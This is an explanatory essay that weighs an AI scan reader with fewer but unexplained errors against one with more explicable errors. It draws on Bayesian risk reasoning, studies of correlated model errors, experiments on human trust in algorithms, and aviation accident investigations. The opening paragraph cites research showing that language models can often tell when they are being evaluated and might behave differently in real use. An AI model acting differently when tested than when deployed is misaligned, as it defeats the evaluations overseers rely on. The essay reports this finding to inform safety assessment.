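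Some language models pose a further difficulty because they can recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that can tell the difference might behave differently in use, and ordinary tests would not show this, however many were run.

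Engineers usually have to calculate the probability of very rare accidents from a model of how the system works. The physicist John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, objected in 1976 that an analysis of something as complex as a reactor is quite likely to contain a serious error, which makes a tiny calculated probability meaningless. The arithmetic supports his objection. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disastrous misreading at one in a million scans, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the real figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. An unexplained failure is evidence that the people who assessed the system misunderstood it, so it can multiply the estimated risk of a rare disaster while hardly changing the ordinary error rate.

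### Whether different models fail on the same cases

A hospital that suspects that B has a hidden defect might switch to another product or have a second model check B's readings. Neither helps much if the other model has the same weakness. If A and B erred independently, A would misread about 2% of the scans that B misreads, and both would fail on about 20 scans a year. But if they share 700 errors, as in the earlier example, A would catch far fewer of B's errors than the hospital would expect from A's error rate.

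Language models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

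*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so the paper used a measure of similarity that corrects for this.

Part of the similarity may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer, and the scorer will count this as a shared error. Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that about 6.5% of the questions in one popular test contain a mistake. As models improve, such questions will account for a larger share of their supposed errors. This could explain some of the trend towards similar mistakes, but probably not the models' shared behaviour in choosing job applicants, which has no comparable answer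 key.

To the extent that the similarity is real, an unexplained failure in one product is also evidence about its competitors. If B misses an obvious tumour and its rivals were trained on much the same images, hospitals that use those rivals should become a little more worried about them. But the evidence of similarity comes from language models, and models that read scans may be more alike or less.

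### Systematic and scattered errors

A model can also be compared with itself, by giving it the same task many times. If it makes the same mistake every time, the error is systematic and will keep coming back. If it succeeds on some runs and fails in various ways on others, the errors are scattered. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by splitting a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. They define incoherence as

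variance ÷ total error,

so a model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one that is right on average but erratic has an incoherence of 1.

Researchers tested leading models of the time on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied across experiments, but in several the larger and more capable models were more incoherent than the smaller ones.

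This and the finding that capable models make the same mistakes can both be true, because incoherence is a share of the error, not an amount. If a better model cuts its systematic errors from 8% of tasks to 2%, and its scattered errors from 2% to 1%, the scattered share rises from a fifth to a third although both kinds have become rarer. Other models could still share the systematic errors that remain. The tasks also differ, since a multiple-choice question takes a single step, while a long programming task gives a model hundreds of chances to go wrong in a new way.

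For the hospital, the distinction affects the likelihood ratio. Reading a scan is more like answering a multiple-choice question than carrying out a long project. A strange misreading by B is therefore more likely to recur than one strange action by an agent halfway through a day's work, and it deserves more attention. The hospital should expect a good deal of erratic behaviour from such an agent even if it has no hidden defect.

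### When an unexplained failure is only noise

Some failures have no cause that would help anyone predict the next one. A difficult scan may be so close to the border between "normal" and "suspicious" that slight electronic noise in the scanner changes the result. Investigators will find no deeper reason, and the hospital would be wrong to conclude from this that a disaster is coming.

The Bayesian calculation already allows for this. The 2% chance of an odd, unexplained failure in a system without a defect is the chance that noise produces one. If noise is more common than the hospital assumed, the failure is weaker evidence of a defect. Suppose that a sound system has a 20% chance of such a failure in a year and a defective one a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2.5, and the failure raises the probability of a defect from 1% to only about 2.5%. The objection doesn't refute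 the argument from signal value, but it shows that a failure isn't alarming just because nobody can explain it. The hospital also needs to know how often sound systems fail inexplicably.

Engineers can learn something about whether an error is likely to recur without knowing its cause. Running B again on the same scan can mislead, because software that always gives the same answer to the same input will repeat a fluke as well as a real weakness. Making small changes to the scan is more informative. If B still misses the tumour after engineers shift the image by a millimetre, brighten it slightly and add a little grain, the error covers a range of similar scans. If the error disappears under every such change, it was probably a borderline case.

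The hospital can also check whether the errors cluster. If B's 1,000 errors fall at random on 20 equally busy scanners, each scanner should have about 50, usually between 36 and 64. A scanner with 80 errors almost certainly has something wrong with it, or with the way B handles its images, even if each error looks like bad luck. Repeated runs also reduce random errors. If a model errs at random on 5% of its runs, taking the majority answer from three independent runs lowers the error rate to about 0.7% of cases. Repetition won't fix a systematic error, because all three runs will give the same wrong answer.

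These checks can only find patterns that someone thinks to look for. The 80 errors stand out because the hospital sorted its records by scanner. If the errors had depended on the patient's posture, which nobody writes down, they would have been spread across all 20 machines and looked like noise.

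## How people judge AI errors in experiments

The hospital can calculate how much an unexplained failure should worry it, but its radiologists will decide for themselves whether to keep using the software. Psychologists and economists have measured how people react when an algorithm errs, and some of their experiments separate the number of errors from the kind. Other studies have asked people whether they would give up accuracy for an explanation. The results seem to conflict, because people say they put accuracy first but abandon accurate systems after errors that look odd.

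### Trust before and after an error

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this tendency. In three of them, people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

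In four of the experiments, the researchers divided people into groups that saw the model's predictions, a person's predictions, both, or neither. In the fifth, everyone saw both. People who saw predictions also saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether the model or the person would make the predictions that determined their bonus. The person was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was someone else.

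The model was the better bet in every experiment. The human forecasters' average error was 15 to 29% larger for the students and 90 to 97% larger for the states, so the model's advantage on the second task was almost the same ratio as B's advantage over A. Yet most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human, and they were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, although in one experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

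People had reason to lose some confidence in the model, because they had expected far too much of it. In the largest experiment, with 1,036 people, the researchers asked how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

| | Model | Human forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess before seeing either perform | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Average guess after seeing both perform | 15.8 | 8.6 |
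| Actual number | 6.0 | 2.2 |

Both guesses roughly halved but were still too high. People who had seen the two forecasters still expected the model to get almost twice as many states right, so they had at least as much reason to bet on it as before, yet they did so less often. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

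People were more lenient with human forecasters than with the model. Seeing the model perform made people less confident in it in all four experiments that tested this. Seeing a person perform had that effect in only one, even though the person's errors were larger. When asked to compare the two, people thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and humans were better at learning from mistakes.

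Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise the estimate. The advice was an average of other people's guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe it either as coming from people or as the output of an algorithm. They measured its influence as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate),

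which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. When 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, the average was 0.45 for advice labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 for the same advice labelled as other people's. The difference was similar for forecasts of how songs would rank in the charts and of whether one stranger would find another attractive. A group of 119 researchers who saw the materials for the last task predicted that people would prefer the human advice.

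In another experiment, Logg and colleagues used the same airline task but did not show people anyone's past predictions. When asked whose estimate should determine their bonus, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant and 66% chose it over themselves. Logg and colleagues point out that this is compatible with the earlier results, because people in those experiments also preferred the model, or were indifferent, until they saw it perform. People seem to trust algorithms at first but lose that trust quickly.

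Professionals may start out with less trust in algorithms than other people have. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 people who worked in American national security, and these experts gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants, who gave it more weight. A hospital's radiologists might be similarly reluctant to use an algorithm's advice.

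A German survey also suggests that the double standard comes from experience with errors. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) asked 3,086 people how often algorithms err when assessing borrowers, offenders, job applicants and people's health habits, and what error rates they would accept. On average, people guessed that about one decision in four was wrong, and would accept rates 14 to 21 percentage points lower. The survey also asked about human experts for three of the tasks, and people did not consistently expect or accept more errors from algorithms than from experts, or the reverse.

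Dietvorst has since proposed, with Soaham Bharti, that people dislike algorithms partly because algorithms are so consistent. Chicago Booth, where they did the work, describes their finding that the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12. A forecaster who is sometimes perfect and sometimes terrible can therefore seem better than one who is always slightly wrong. In their experiments, people accepted a higher risk of a very bad forecast for a better chance of a nearly perfect one. For example, if an error felt as bad as the square root of its size, an algorithm that was always off by 4 would have a felt error of 2. A person who was exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half would have a larger average error, 5 instead of 4, but an average felt error of only about 1.6.

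This may explain why people prefer their own forecasts of sales or exam results, but it hardly applies to A and B. A scan reading is either right or wrong, so there are no near misses to compare, and B is right more often. If radiologists turn against B, it is more likely because of what its errors look like.

### Errors on easy tasks

In two older experiments, people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid that failed only on difficult trials, only on easy trials, or on both. After failures on easy trials, people trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall. This reaction is counterproductive because an aid that fails only where people can manage without it is still very useful. The psychologists who ran the experiments suggested telling operators specifically where an aid is weak.

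Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation, which they call human projection. People assume that whatever is difficult for humans is difficult for AI too, or in symbols

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI,

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). They then draw the conclusions that would be right for a human. Suppose a strong student gets an easy question wrong 1% of the time and a weak student 10% of the time, while on a hard question the figures are 60% and 90%. A wrong answer to the easy question is ten times as likely from the weak student, but a wrong answer to the hard one only 1.5 times as likely. These are the likelihood ratios of Bayes' rule, and they explain why a teacher learns more from the easy mistake. The same reasoning goes wrong for a machine that is about equally likely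 to fail on either question.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave the 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. It answered 82% correctly, against 67% for adults recruited online, and failed on roughly a fifth of the questions whether people found them easy or hard. When 911 people predicted its performance, they gave it about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly, which was too optimistic, and 65% for the hardest, which was too pessimistic. That model is long out of date, but the experiment measured what people expected of it.

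The researchers then revealed how ChatGPT had done on one other question. They estimated that failing a typical question that was easy for humans lowered people's expectations of ChatGPT only about 5 percentage points more than failing a typical hard one. They also estimated that succeeding on a hard question raised expectations about 13 points more than succeeding on an easy one.

Projection can also lead an organisation to use AI for everything or for nothing. A manager who thinks ability is a single scale will conclude that an AI that beats people at one kind of task must also beat them at the other kinds. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, with complete projection, a manager who keeps learning from results will never settle on using AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that would be best.

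One experiment used two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easier set and 23% of the harder set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a human or the AI, saw each result, and then chose who would do ten more of each kind. Choosing people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones was best. It would get an average of 14.4 of the 20 problems right, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for people alone.

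Half the participants were shown an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. The other half were shown the same AI as an impersonal "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI all the problems, compared with 15% in the black box group. The black box group also made the best choice more often (73% against 55%). The experiment had only 117 participants, and an earlier version with 309 found the first difference but not the second. The researchers think many people in the earlier version misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the problems by school level in the later one.

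A vendor that gives B a name and a friendly voice might therefore make its errors harder to interpret. Radiologists would be more inclined to judge B as they would a colleague, and might either trust it with every kind of scan or stop using it. Dividing the scans between the two systems would also require radiologists to accept that B is excellent at some readings and poor at others that look simpler.

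### Equally useless answers

In the mathematics experiments, strange errors and ordinary ones concerned different questions. Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment that kept the question the same and compared equally useless answers that differed only in how strange they were. They used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey compares a parent's question with a store of prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. Humans have checked these answers, so they are sound, but Dewey sometimes shows one that doesn't address what the parent wanted to know.

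The researchers searched real conversations for pairs in which two parents asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers. Other parents rated how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question the same way. For example, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on brands of baby food. The final five pairs each had answers with the same median usefulness but very different ratings for reasonableness.

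Each participant, a current or expecting parent, read three helpful conversations with the chatbot Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Dewey's mistakes were reasonable in the conversations shown to 451 people and unreasonable in those shown to the other 454. Both groups lowered their estimate of how often Dewey was right and trusted it less, but the estimate fell 80% more after unreasonable mistakes, and trust fell 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% and 1.3%, respectively, used it.

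The difference in choices is solid evidence that people penalise strangeness itself, since both groups saw the same number of equally useless answers. The difference in later use is weaker evidence because it amounts to about 15 people against 6, and it could easily have been much larger or smaller in another sample.

Dreyfuss and Raux consider the reaction a mistake. Dewey shows whichever answer scores highest on its own measure of similarity, which differs from a human sense of similarity. A bizarre answer therefore isn't a sign that Dewey works badly, and parents rate most of its answers as very useful. But a parent who had seen five conversations and didn't know how Dewey works could still reasonably infer from a bizarre answer that it works badly. If chatbots that reply about baby food to a question about car seats tend to be worse than others, such a reply is evidence of a bad chatbot.

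The strange answers were also less dangerous in one respect. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food will see that the reply doesn't answer the question. The mistakes that reduced trust in Dewey the most were probably the ones users would notice soonest.

### Strange errors with a clear pattern

An error can be strange but predictable, as the goblins in OpenAI's models were once the company knew the cause. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which the errors followed a pattern people could learn. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complicated. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50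 cents if it succeeded.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complicated ones. That difference could easily be chance, though the researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more. Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them slightly more. After five errors, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less if the errors were on simple diagrams, but the researchers found this only by searching the data afterwards.

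This result is close to Dreyfuss and Raux's, although the two seem to conflict. In the mathematics experiment, failing an easy problem lowered the expected chance of success by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one, which is worth 2.5 cents when the reward is 50 cents. Anthis and colleagues found a difference of about 1 cent, with a margin of error of about 2 cents, so their experiment was too small to rule out a difference of 2.5 cents. It makes a much larger difference unlikely, at least for this kind of task.

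They suggest that people respond to alignment, which is how well the pattern of errors fits what people expected, and to clarity, which is how certain people are about where the tool will fail. A pocket calculator is nothing like a human, since it is superb at arithmetic but can't read a sentence, yet people rely on it because they know exactly what it can do. A tool that always fails on simple diagrams is odd, but users can learn the rule from ten examples. Dewey's users saw two strange mistakes with no obvious connection and couldn't tell when the next would come.

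If this is right, users care about legibility, and an error that no human would make reduces their trust only a little once they know when to expect it. A's errors could then be as strange as B's without losing much trust, provided that the hospital can tell its radiologists which scans cause them. Anthis and colleagues propose testing this by tying errors to inconspicuous features, such as unusual characters in a label, or by scattering them at random. They expect such errors to reduce reliance more than failures on easy tasks do, but have not yet shown this.

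People's bids also responded weakly to the error rate itself. If someone expected the tool to succeed as often on the new diagrams as it had in the demonstration, using it would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five, a difference of 20 cents. The actual bids differed by about 6 cents. Some of this gap is understandable, since people had to write the descriptions themselves and the new diagrams varied in difficulty. But if people respond this weakly to a change from 10% errors to 50%, few radiologists are likely to notice the difference between 2% and 1%.

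### Asking people to trade accuracy for explanation

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of how people weigh explainability against accuracy, with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. In the first few, people rated how important it was that an AI's decisions be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The average rating in representative samples from both countries was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were higher when the stakes were high and when the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines in short supply. They hardly differed between AIs that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90% of the time.

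Unlike those questions, Studies 3B and 3C made people trade accuracy against explainability. People moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The decisions concerned vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, job applications and standby seats on flights. Both the 112 people in Study 3B and the 1,344 in Study 3C favoured accuracy on average. They favoured it more strongly when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions under which people had rated explanations as most important.

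The preference for accuracy was clear but modest. In both studies, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider, so many answers must have favoured explanation. The effects of stakes and scarcity were extremely small in Study 3C, where each person saw only one combination of the two. Nussberger and colleagues told people that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes and that, in practice, it is often less explainable. They acknowledge that mentioning mistakes could have inflated the value people put on accuracy.

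The larger difficulty for the hospital is that the slider ran between extremes. An AI that is not at all accurate is useless however well people understand it, so it is unsurprising that people leaned towards accuracy. That preference doesn't show whether they would accept 2 errors per 100 scans instead of 1 in return for explanations. The survey questions also covered understanding an AI's decisions in general, not just its errors.

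Nussberger and colleagues are uneasy about their result. They use the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for using answers now and hoping to understand them later. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing how it works may not foresee how it will interact with another drug. People in the studies were most willing to accept answers without understanding them where an unforeseen interaction would do the most damage.

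For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) organised two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability, in two medical and two non-medical situations. They favoured accuracy in the medical situations, but in the non-medical ones they valued explanations at least as much. Those who favoured accuracy pointed to the effects of decisions on individuals and society, and to more efficient services. Those who favoured explanations said that they help people learn and improve their prospects, and make bias easier to find and correct.

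Some of these reasons depend on what the person affected can do with an explanation. A rejected job applicant who learns the reason can acquire a missing qualification or challenge an unfair rule. A patient can do much less with an explanation of how software read a scan correctly. Nigam Shah makes nearly the same distinction when he calls for explanations of decisions about jobs, bail and loans, but not of medical decisions. Thirty-six jurors can't represent a country, but their votes are closer to an informed judgement than answers people give on a slider in a few minutes.

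Explanations matter more to people when accuracy is equal. For the position paper *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to choose among three equally accurate AIs. One could not explain how it reached its answers. The other two explained their reasoning truthfully, but one used reasoning that might feel foreign to a human, while the other's was designed to mirror that of a thoughtful, informed person. A clear majority preferred the human-like reasoner in 5 of 16 areas, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting. People were least likely to have a preference among the AIs for forecasting the weather and scheduling meetings.

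The survey is useful because it distinguishes an explanation from a human-like explanation. When people ranked more detailed versions of the three AIs for driving a car and allocating kidneys, they put two human-like reasoners that were easy to understand first and second. They ranked third an AI whose reasoning was foreign but also easy to understand, and which they could modify. People apparently value both understandable and human-like reasoning, though the description of one AI as "thoughtful" and "informed" may have made it more attractive. Most respondents also called accuracy essential. The survey supports choosing the system with explicable errors when two systems are equally accurate, but A and B are not equally accurate.

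What people say about explanations also differs from what they do with them. Harvard economist Alex Chan had people act as loan officers and decide which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real $10,000 loan. *Explanations on Mute* (Harvard Business School AI Institute, 2025) reports that about 80% chose to see an AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see how the AI had arrived at them. People whose bonus depended on repayment were especially likely to avoid the explanation when it might involve race or gender. When Chan replaced those details with arbitrary ones, the difference almost disappeared, so these people were avoiding uncomfortable facts rather than explanations in general.

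A second experiment removed the moral conflict. An AI had rated a loan as high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the applicant's employment, and people said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because anyone who knew that the AI had penalised the gap could conclude that the rating was wrong. But people cut their offers by 25.6%. Their offers rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

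A radiologist is in a similar position. The patient's history may show that the usual cause of A's errors is present, but a radiologist can recognize this only by looking up that cause. The hospital therefore can't assume that its staff will use the available explanations of A's errors, and may need to build warnings into their routine.

### Why people leave systems they say they want

People who put accuracy first can still abandon the more accurate system because they misjudge how accurate it is. In the surveys, the researchers state each AI's accuracy. Parents who try Dewey have to estimate its accuracy from a few conversations, and they treat a bizarre answer as evidence that Dewey is inaccurate. They leave because they believe they are choosing accuracy.

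Personal experience is a poor guide to small error rates. Suppose a radiologist watches AI system A read 100 scans and system B read another 100. On average, A makes 2 errors per 100 scans and B makes 1, but B still has an almost 40% chance of making at least as many errors as A. The radiologist can't reliably tell from the count which system is better, so a memorable error may decide which one they prefer. If B's one mistake was to miss a tumour that any medical student would have seen, B will probably seem worse.

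Bad estimates can't be the whole explanation. After seeing the model err, people in the airline experiment still expected it to do better, but fewer of them chose it. Nussberger and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people avoided a joke-recommending program because they found it opaque, although they knew it outperformed humans. Some people evidently dislike relying on a system they don't understand, or feel differently about a machine's mistakes than about their own, even when they accept that the machine performs better.

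Several of these reactions were reasonable responses to real risk. People were right to bid less for a tool that failed more often, and to expect less of a forecasting model after learning it was far from perfect. A single odd failure can also justify some alarm if it reveals a lot about the risk of further failures. The users of the target-finding aid would have been right to stop relying on it for easy targets.

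In other cases, people mistake strange errors for a sign of poor performance. ChatGPT's success rate was about the same on easy and hard questions, so failing an easy question was no special sign that it would fail a hard one. The chatbot Dewey was equally good whether or not parents happened to see its odder mistakes. Betting on a human forecaster with twice the model's error was a mistake whatever the errors looked like.

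The hospital can check which kind of reaction its radiologists are having. If they report that B missed an obvious tumour, the hospital can compare B with A on obvious tumours and then on harder scans. If B does worse only on the obvious tumours, the radiologists should double-check those and keep using B for the rest. If B does as well as before on both, the strange error was probably isolated.

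None of these experiments tested the hospital's choice between fewer errors and explicable ones. Dietvorst and colleagues compared a model with humans and did not vary how well people understood the model. They thought transparency might make people more comfortable with an algorithm, or less willing to use it because its errors would be obvious in advance. Dreyfuss and Raux varied how strange the errors were but did not explain any of them. A direct test would give people two systems, one with a known error rate of 2% and a stated cause for each error, and another with a known error rate of 1% and no stated causes, and record which one they continued to use.

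### What lost trust could cost

Until someone runs that test, the hospital can at least work out how much trust B could lose before A became the better choice. Suppose that radiologists who ignore the software misread 3% of scans on their own. For every 100 scans that they leave to B, the hospital then avoids 2 errors, and for every 100 that they leave to A, it avoids 1. A prevents more errors overall only if staff use it for more than twice as many scans. In general, A has to be used more than

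(h − 1%) ÷ (h − 2%)

times as much as B, where h is the radiologists' own error rate.

| Radiologists' own error rate | Errors avoided per 100 scans with A | Errors avoided per 100 scans with B | Use of A needed, as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |

The parenting experiment gives a rough idea of what to expect, although it tested parents choosing a link, not radiologists, and A's errors may not look more reasonable than B's. People who saw reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot 1.26 times as often as those who saw unreasonable ones (49% against 39%). If radiologists used A for 49% of scans and B for 39%, and misread 3% of the rest, the hospital would have 2,510 errors a year with A and 2,220 with B. B would still be better, and a ratio of 1.26 is too low to make A the better choice in any row of the table.

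By contrast, the figures for actual use favour A if radiologists working alone misread 3% or 5% of scans. The ratio of 3.3% to 1.3%, about 2.5, is high enough for that, but it is based on about 21 people. At such low rates of use, the choice would barely change the hospital's number of errors, which would be about 2,967 with A and 2,974 with B.

The hospital can also try to reduce this problem by requiring radiologists to consult the software, publishing its measured error rate, and warning them in advance that some of B's errors will look absurd. This may not be enough, since many people in the forecasting experiments had seen the model perform better and still chose not to rely on it.

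## How finding causes lowers the later error rate

So far, A has made 2,000 errors every year and B 1,000. But if engineers can find and remove the causes of A's errors, A's yearly total will fall, perhaps below B's. The hospital then has to ask how fast it will fall, because A harms more patients than B in the meantime. Aviation has the longest record of finding the causes of failures and fixing them. Its regulators have also had to decide whether to let an aircraft fly before anyone knew what had gone wrong with it.

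### What an accident investigation does

Most countries follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The country where the aircraft is registered, the airline's country and the countries of the designer and manufacturer may each send a representative.

The lead country must first protect the evidence by guarding the wreckage and recovering the flight recorders. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, does this. It sends a team of specialists, each of whom leads a group on one subject, such as the engines, the structure or the crew's actions. The manufacturer and the airline usually supply experts to these groups because they know the aircraft best. The NTSB keeps their lawyers and insurers out of the groups, and its own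 staff write the analysis.

Annex 13 makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and keeps it separate from any proceedings over blame, because a pilot who expects to be prosecuted has good reason not to admit misreading a dial. If investigators never hear about the mistake, they can't recommend a better dial. Annex 13 therefore restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements, and American law bars the use of the NTSB's reports in lawsuits for damages.

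Once the groups have established the facts, the investigators look for causes. Annex 13 distinguishes causes, which led to the accident, from contributing factors, whose absence would have made it less likely or less severe. Investigators can test for a contributing factor by asking whether the outcome would probably have been better without it. In major cases, the members of the NTSB vote at a public meeting on a statement of "probable cause". They call it "probable" because they are choosing the explanation that best fits the evidence, and they may revise it.

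The investigators then recommend changes, and they can do so before they have settled the cause. The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but the US Department of Transportation has to answer them within 90 days, and Annex 13 sets the same limit for governments. Annex 13 also asks for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible.

A sound investigation can still fail to find a cause. In March 1991, a Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed near Colorado Springs, killing 25 people, and the NTSB could not explain the crash in its 1992 report. In 1994, another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in much the same way, killing 132. In 1996, the crew of a third regained control after a similar upset and could describe what they had felt. Investigators needed these two later events to conclude that a valve in the rudder's control unit could jam and push the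 rudder the opposite way from the pilot's command. The NTSB gave this as the probable cause of the Pittsburgh crash in 1999, and in 2001 it revised its report on the first crash to match. Regulators then ordered a redesigned rudder system.

### Decisions taken before the cause is known

The Comet was the world's first jet airliner. On 10 January 1954, one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. The British airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets, and a committee drew up a list of possible causes while the Royal Navy searched the seabed for wreckage. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. Engineers made dozens of modifications that together dealt with every cause the committee considered plausible. For example, they added armour to keep pieces of a broken engine out of the fuel tanks. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April, a second Comet broke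 up near Naples, killing 21 people.

The authorities then withdrew the Comet's permission to fly, and government engineers put a whole cabin in a tank of water and pumped the pressure up and down to imitate flights. The cabin tore open after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including many real ones the aircraft had made before the test. The aircraft lost near Elba had made about 1,300 flights, and the one lost near Naples about 900. The public inquiry under Lord Cohen reported in 1955 that metal fatigue had burst the cabin near Elba and had probably caused the Naples accident too.

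The manufacturer had tested a section of cabin for fatigue, and it had survived more than 16,000 pressure cycles. But engineers had earlier pumped the same section up to about twice its working pressure to check its strength. That had stretched the metal at the weakest points and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet carrying passengers.

The Boeing 787 returned to service with its failures less fully explained than the Comet's eventually were. On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, a battery in another 787 gave off smoke over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft. Boeing's safety analysis had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown only about 52,000. If the analysis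 had been right, the chance of two or more such events by then would have been about one in 70,000, so it was almost certainly wrong.

In April 2013, the FAA let the 787 fly again with a redesigned battery system. Some changes, such as better insulation between the cells and tighter limits on charging, were meant to make a battery failure less likely. The most important change would work whatever made a battery fail. Boeing enclosed each battery in a steel box, which would starve a fire of oxygen, with a pipe to carry the fumes out of the aircraft. In its final report, in late 2014, the NTSB traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one cell but could not establish what had caused the short circuit. Japanese investigators reached a similar result for the second battery. By then, the box had contained the damage from a real failure, when a cell overheated in a 787 on the ground in Tokyo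 in January 2014.

The Comet's modifications could protect passengers only if the true cause was on the committee's list. If a committee is 80% sure its list is complete, there is a 20% chance the fleet is as dangerous as before, however well the engineers do the work. The steel box works whatever sets the battery on fire. It can still fail if the fire is hotter than its designers expected, but engineers can test for that by burning batteries, while they have no way to test whether a list of causes is missing the real one.

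To contain a failure, people have to know what it does and where it happens. Nothing could have contained a cabin that burst at high altitude, so the safe decision in March 1954 was to keep the Comets grounded. A misread scan is more like the battery. It hurts nobody until someone acts on it, so the hospital has a chance to contain B's errors without knowing why they happen.

### The mathematics of reliability growth

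Containment leaves the number of failures unchanged. To reduce it, engineers have to remove causes, and reliability engineers have worked out how far that can go. They group failures with the same cause into a failure mode. After a round of repairs,

new failure rate = unrepaired modes + residue of repaired modes + modes not yet seen.

Repairs are imperfect, so a repaired failure mode still produces some failures. If the mode produced failures at a rate λ and the repair removes a share d of them, the remaining rate, or residue, is (1 − d) × λ.

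Suppose that A's 2,000 errors a year consist of 1,000 from modes that engineers will repair this year, 900 from modes that they know about but leave alone, and 100 from modes that have yet to appear. If the repairs are 80% effective, next year's errors will be

900 + 0.2 × 1,000 + 100 = 1,200,

which is 40% fewer. A's repair rate, the share of its remaining errors that engineers remove each year by finding and fixing causes, is then 40%.

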